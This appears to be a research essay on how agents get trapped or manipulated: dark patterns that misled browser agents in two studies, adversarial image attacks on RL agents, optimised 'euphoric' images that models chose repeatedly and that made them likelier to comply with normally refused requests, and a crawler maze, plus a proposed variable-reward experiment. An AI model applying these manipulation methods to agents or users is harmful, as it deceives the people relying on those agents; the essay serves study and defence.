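Removing the intrinsic reward is enough to keep noise from being more rewarding than the task. Le and colleagues used an agent without curiosity as a reference in their television maze because the trap does not affect such an agent, even while it is learning. Freezing the weights also prevents false rewards from training the agent, but it preserves whatever the agent has already learned, so a curious agent that spent its training in front of a television may keep going back to it.

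Attackers can still deceive a frozen agent about what it sees. Behzadan and Munir describe an attack that altered the images shown to trained Atari agents to lead them into a situation the attacker had chosen. In three of five games, it succeeded about 70% of the time in fewer than 40 steps.

Random noise can also do harm in this way. In *Adversarial Attacks to Reward Machine-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a 50% noise level in one agent's perception gave it an 80% chance of failing its task and increased the time it needed by 71%. The noise misled the agents rather than attracting them, and some failures occurred because an agent lost track of which stage of its task it had reached.

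Most language-model agents run with frozen weights, so attacks on them usually manipulate their inputs. For example, *AgentSnare* (2026) uses a decoy environment to delay language-model hacking agents.

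## Interfaces and stimuli built to capture language-model agents

Anyone who owns a web page controls part of what a visiting agent reads, which makes the web a natural place to manipulate agents with frozen weights. Companies have long used dark patterns on human visitors. These are interface designs that deceive or pressure people into choices they would not otherwise make, such as a pre-ticked box consenting to data sharing. Two studies have tested dark patterns on language-model agents that operate a browser. They show that a page can steer an agent into a wrong choice, but they were not designed to measure whether a page can keep an agent from leaving.

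### Dark patterns and browser agents

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, built 16 websites, each with one dark pattern and an ordinary task such as buying a product or posting a comment. Six agents attempted the tasks. Four were general-purpose models that controlled the browser through a program called Browser Use, and two were products designed to operate computers, OpenAI's Operator and Anthropic's Claude Computer Use. The prompt allowed every agent to stop if it was stuck or did not want to continue. Twenty-two people also each did eight tasks alone and eight while supervising Operator, so the human avoidance rate for each pattern comes from only about eleven people.

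The table shows the seven patterns that caught people or agents most often. The agent column covers five agents and excludes the one based on GPT-4o.

| Pattern | What the site does | Agents caught, of five | People alone who avoided it | People supervising Operator who avoided it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad defaults | Ticks a consent box in advance | 3 (2 asked the user) | 33% | 80% |
| Trick questions | Words a choice confusingly | 2 (2 asked) | 46% | 82% |
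| Forced disclosure | Demands more information or consent than the task needs | 3 (2 asked) | 25% | 50% |
| Hidden information | Makes relevant details look irrelevant | 3 (2 asked) | 20% | 33% |
| Forced registration | Makes an optional account look compulsory | 1 (1 asked) | 40% | 25% |
| Bait and switch | Leads to a different result from the one it offers | 3 | 70% | 92% |
| Hiding information | Slips an extra item into the shopping cart | 3 | 70% | 100% |

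The other nine patterns, which include false urgency, scarcity claims and shaming, were much weaker. At least 83% of people avoided each of them alone, and none worked on more than one of the five agents. The three Browser Use agents in the table each fell for six of the 16 patterns, and Claude Computer Use fell for two. Operator fell for none, but it handed the decision back to the user on five.

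The agents seldom recognised a pattern, even when they avoided it. GPT-4o resisted an emotional appeal only because it picked the first item with a reasonable price. When agents did notice a problem, they often did not act on it. Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek V3 both remarked on the ticked consent box but did not untick it, and Claude 3.7 saw a duplicate item in its cart but went on to the checkout. Tang and colleagues attribute this to the agents' focus on completing the task, which made any extra step unattractive. Hurrying to finish makes an agent easy to trick into a bad purchase, but it is nearly the opposite of lingering too long.

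Supervision helped participants avoid dark patterns, though less than the paper's text suggests. Tang and colleagues count an improvement in 14 of the 16 tasks, but their figures show that avoidance rose in ten, stayed at 100% in four and fell in two. Participants supervised by watching a recording of Operator, which they could pause, let run or skip. Many of the gains came from people abandoning a task when the agent did something unexpected, without having noticed the dark pattern. Participants reported noticing no dark pattern in 66% of cases when supervising and 59% when working alone.

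All the supervised rates below 90% were for the five patterns where Operator had asked the user to decide. Asking for confirmation is a sensible safeguard, but here the users were vulnerable to these patterns too.

None of the 16 patterns used variable rewards. Nagging, which repeatedly interrupts the user, is the closest in form, but it offers no reward. The researchers had also excluded nine patterns from an existing classification, some because they did not suit short experiments. A variable schedule has to deliver several rewards before it can have much effect, so one brief task per website would be a poor way to test it.

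Ersoy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents*, tested six web agents, including Browser Use, with 14 dark patterns and three underlying models. Agents shown a single dark pattern fell for it 41% of the time on average. The agents that were better at completing tasks were also the most vulnerable, which fits the explanation that a focus on finishing causes the mistakes. Some patterns that had no effect alone worked when combined with others.

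Warnings in the prompt gave limited protection. Those that explained step by step how to avoid a particular pattern worked best, reducing susceptibility by around 32% on average. If that is a relative reduction, an agent that starts at 41% would still fall for about 28% of the patterns. The study's examples, such as a cookie pop-up and a warranty that the shop adds to the cart, again rely on a single wrong click or missed correction. Both studies used models from 2024 and 2025, so current agents may do better or worse.

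### Images optimised to be preferred

The strongest evidence that a designed stimulus can make a model return to it repeatedly comes from *AI Wellbeing*, a 2026 project led by Richard Ren at the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit. The researchers made "euphorics", which are texts, images or other inputs optimised to rank as high as possible in a model's preferences, and "dysphorics", which are optimised to rank as low as possible.

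They began by asking models to choose between pairs of experiences, such as different conversations with a user. Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, explains that they summarised the answers with a Thurstonian model, a statistical method that gives every option an average value μ and a spread σ. Under the usual assumption that values vary along a bell curve, the probability of choosing A over B is

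Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. If both options have a spread of 1 and their averages differ by 2, the model picks the better one about 92% of the time.

A program makes a euphoric image by starting from random noise and gradually changing the pixels to raise the preference score. *AI "Euphorics" Experiments* (2026), a walk-through of the paper, follows one image made for the model Qwen 2.5 VL 72B. Its score began at about −2, passed that of the best natural image after around 75 steps and levelled off near +4.5. The result looked like coloured static to people, but models described such images as kittens, pandas, smiling faces or gardens. When the researchers mixed 30 images with 644 written descriptions, the euphoric images ranked above at least 97% of the descriptions, including one in which cancer is cured.

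The repeated-choice test then offered a model four options that looked alike. Each led to images from a different pool: euphoric, good natural, poor natural or dysphoric. The model had to try every option in the first four rounds and could choose freely afterwards. A model choosing at random would pick the euphoric option 25% of the time.

| Model | Share of choices for the euphoric option over 100 rounds |
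|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 VL 32B | 61% |
| Qwen 3 VL 32B | 78% |
| Qwen 2.5 VL 72B | 82% |

These models learned from the results which option led to the euphoric images, and kept returning to it. The Center for AI Safety calls this "addiction-like behavior" and "strong and repetitive drug-seeking". But as the walk-through describes it, the experiment shows only a stable preference, because the model had to choose something in every round and gave up nothing by choosing the euphoric option. A player that always chose its favourite after the four compulsory rounds would choose it about 97% of the time, so even the largest model chose other options fairly often. To show that a model has trouble giving up the images, an experiment would have to let it leave or penalise it for staying.

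Gioino's (2026) news report for Fortune, *Addiction, emotional distress, dread of dull tasks*, went further and described "human-like levels of addiction". However, a share of choices among four free options does not measure addiction in models or in people.

The project also found that the prospect of euphoric images made models slightly more willing to comply with requests they would normally refuse.

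### Preference and surprise

Euphoric images look like static on a television, but they attract a model for a different reason. A curious agent gets less reward from an image it can predict, whereas a euphoric image can keep its high preference score even when the model can predict it exactly.

The optimisation provides some evidence against a general preference for noise. The random image at the start and the euphoric one at the end both look like static to a person, yet the first scored −2 and the second +4.5. Each is a single frame, so this doesn't show how a model would respond to a real noisy television, where the images keep changing. In the repeated-choice test, all four options drew their images from pools, so the presence of variety alone cannot explain why models preferred one option to the others.

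Williams describes a 2026 study in which Gilg and others found a direction in a model's activations that tracked its preferences between tasks. Strengthening this direction could make the model choose a task it would otherwise have rejected. The effect did not appear in a larger model from another family, and removing the direction left ordinary choices almost unchanged, so the direction can be only part of the mechanism. Still, the finding suggests that an attacker could influence a model's choices through its preferences without making anything unpredictable.

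Euphoric images are limited as weapons because, according to *AI “Euphorics” Experiments*, an image made for one model has little or no effect on another. An attacker would need to know which model an agent uses and, for the pixel-by-pixel method, have access to its weights. Milder visual influence may be more practical. Cherep's *Visual Persuasion* studies how systematic changes to images affect models' choices, because agents increasingly decide what to click on or buy. However, an image would also have to outweigh any task the agent had been given, and the models in the repeated-choice test had no other task.

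### What the preferences mean

The researchers call their subject "functional wellbeing" and define it by behaviour. The Center for AI Safety's *New Research on AI Wellbeing* says the work is agnostic about consciousness. It cites the effects of euphorics on measures the researchers had not optimised as evidence of a common underlying state. For example, models' ratings of their own happiness rose from 5.3 to 6.5 out of 7. The researchers advise against scaling up work on dysphorics, in case these inputs harm something that matters morally. Gioino reports that they also acknowledge that training may simply have taught models to give emotionally appropriate answers.

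Williams argues that the evidence could reflect something other than pleasure and displeasure. A model may have preferences without anything that works like pleasure, judge which experiences are good, or play a character who enjoys them. The wording of the questions may encourage such role-play, since asking which experience made a model "more happy" presupposes that it can be happy. The philosopher Jeff Sebo raised a similar doubt in Gioino's article, suggesting that the system might be representing what a helpful assistant would feel.

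Another of Williams's objections concerns a test in which models could end a conversation. Models tended to leave more often when they rated the conversation badly, but Williams points out that they may have learned which topics are inappropriate, which could explain both the low ratings and the exits. There was also no matching test in which a model could seek more of something it rated highly. The repeated-choice test partly fills this gap, but it does not rule out the simpler explanation that the model recognises "kittens" in the static and picks the pleasant picture, as its training would lead it to do.

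*Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) defends this kind of research under certain conditions, including that several measures agree and that the supposed state predicts behaviour outside the setting that produced it. The measures agree fairly well for euphorics. A test with an exit and a competing task would be a better check of whether the state predicts behaviour elsewhere than more choices among images. Xiao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, reject the wider debate about AI welfare as "bullshit", in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of talk that is indifferent to the truth.

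This dispute matters less than the missing exit for judging whether an agent will abandon its task, because a preference could draw the agent away with or without anything like pleasure.

### A maze for web crawlers

A trap can also work on a program that has no preferences. In March 2025 the internet company Cloudflare introduced AI Labyrinth, a tool that protects websites from crawlers, the programs that collect web pages in bulk, often as training data for language models. Site owners can ask crawlers to stay away, but some ignore the request. AI Labyrinth leads these crawlers into a series of pages written by a language model instead of blocking them. The pages contain real facts unrelated to the site and link to more pages of the same kind. Human visitors don't see the links, so Cloudflare can identify a visitor that follows several of them as a bot.

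The maze traps a simple crawler, which keeps a list of addresses it has not visited. The crawler takes one address, downloads the page and adds any new links to the list. If every page in the maze has five new links, each visit removes one address and adds five, so the list never runs out. A crawler that enters with a single address has 4,001 on its list after 1,000 pages.

The pages only need new addresses to keep the crawler going, because it is not rewarded for surprise. It would continue even if every page had the same text, unless its programmer had told it to discard duplicates. An agent rewarded for novelty has a similar weakness when someone supplies endless new images. A limit of 500 pages per site is a simple defence, because it ends the visit however large the maze is.

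AI Labyrinth is a product rather than an experiment, so its existence doesn't show how well the same method would work on a language-model agent. An agent looking for the price of a train ticket has a reason to leave a page about cell biology, so a maze for such an agent would have to look relevant, perhaps with pages that each seem to be one click from the answer. This would resemble a near miss more than a noisy television, because apparent progress would keep the agent there. The Browser Use agents that Tang and colleagues tested might be vulnerable, since they gave up only when a task had become impossible, and an agent in this kind of maze would never get a clear sign of that.

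### How to test variable rewards directly

None of these traps isolates the effect of unpredictability. The slot-machine experiment by Lee and colleagues does not either. Its "fixed" and "variable" conditions refer to the stakes, and the machine paid out at random in both. A direct test would keep the average payment the same and change only when payments arrive.

Suppose an agent can press a button 100 times, under one of three schedules that all pay an average of one point per press.

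| Schedule | Payment | After the payments stop |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 point for every press | One unpaid press reveals it |
| Fixed-ratio | 5 points for every fifth press | Five unpaid presses reveal it |
| Variable-ratio | 5 points with a probability of 20% on each press | No number of unpaid presses proves it |

The constant schedule is a useful baseline, but the most informative comparison is between the other two, which give equally large prizes equally often. On the variable-ratio schedule, agents' totals would vary by chance, with a standard deviation of 20 points after 100 presses. Researchers can avoid this by generating random sequences in advance and using only those with exactly 20 prizes. The agent still cannot predict the next prize, but it ends the first phase with 100 points, as it would on either of the other schedules.

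The agent should be free to leave at any time for another activity, such as sorting words for 0.1 points per item. In the original slot machine task, stopping ended the game, so a model that tended to keep acting had no other activity to switch to. Here, the best strategy is to press the button while it yields points and switch to sorting once it stops.

All agents also need the same goal, because goal instructions strongly affected betting at the slot machine. "Earn as many points as you can" is suitable, but the goal shouldn't be a target, because a target can give an agent a reason to gamble even if unpredictability doesn't attract it. The stake for each press should also be fixed, so that the agent can't raise it.

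After 100 presses, the payments stop without warning, and the researchers measure how long the agent keeps pressing. This is the classic measure of persistence in animals, but it needs a correction because even a sensible agent on the variable-ratio schedule will keep pressing for a while.

The size of the correction depends on what the agent expects. Suppose it thinks there is an even chance that the payments have stopped. After k unpaid presses on the variable-ratio schedule, the probability that the button still works is

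0.8ᵏ / (1 + 0.8ᵏ)

An agent that compares only the next press with the next sorted word should leave when this falls below 0.1, which happens after ten unrewarded presses. On the fixed-ratio schedule, it should leave after five. Even with no attraction to unpredictability, the agent would therefore persist twice as long on the variable schedule, and longer still if it considered what it could earn later from a working button. Persistence is evidence of such an attraction only if it exceeds that of a well-informed player.

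A second version avoids most of this calculation by telling the agent that the button no longer pays. If agents trained on the variable schedule still press it more than those trained on the fixed one, uncertainty about the payments is a poor explanation for the difference, provided the agents understood the message. The researchers could check whether the agents understood by asking each one what the next press will pay.

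Researchers could measure the strength of the pull by raising the payment for sorting step by step and recording when the agent leaves. *The Pain Axis* (2026) uses a similar method for a different purpose. It gives models a button that ends a candidate pain-like state, then offers increasingly valuable alternatives to pressing it. It also includes a fake button that brings no relief, to test whether the button's effect matters or only its description. A test of variable rewards needs the same kind of control. Some agents should read that payments are unpredictable but receive them on the fixed schedule, in case the word "unpredictable" is enough to prompt a story about gambling.

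The prompt should avoid casino language for the same reason. Other models should also try to predict the results from the prompt alone, as Schulz and Scheuber recommend. If those models predict that agents will persist longer after variable rewards, the agents may be repeating psychology textbook accounts of slot machines.

Points may also be a weak reward for a language model, which has no use for them outside the prompt. The researchers could repeat the experiment with euphoric images as the prize. Some agents would receive an image on every fifth press, and others at random on one press in five. If both groups keep pressing equally long, the images account for the attraction. Unpredictability adds to it if agents on the random schedule continue longer, even after an announcement that no more images will come.

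About 100 games per schedule would be enough to reliably detect a difference of two presses if the number of presses typically varies by five from game to game. Each game should start a new conversation. An agent with frozen weights would then carry no habit from one game to the next, so the test would show only how a schedule affects play within a single game. To find out whether variable rewards can create a lasting habit, researchers would need to update the weights during the paid phase, then test the trained agent in a new conversation where the button pays nothing.
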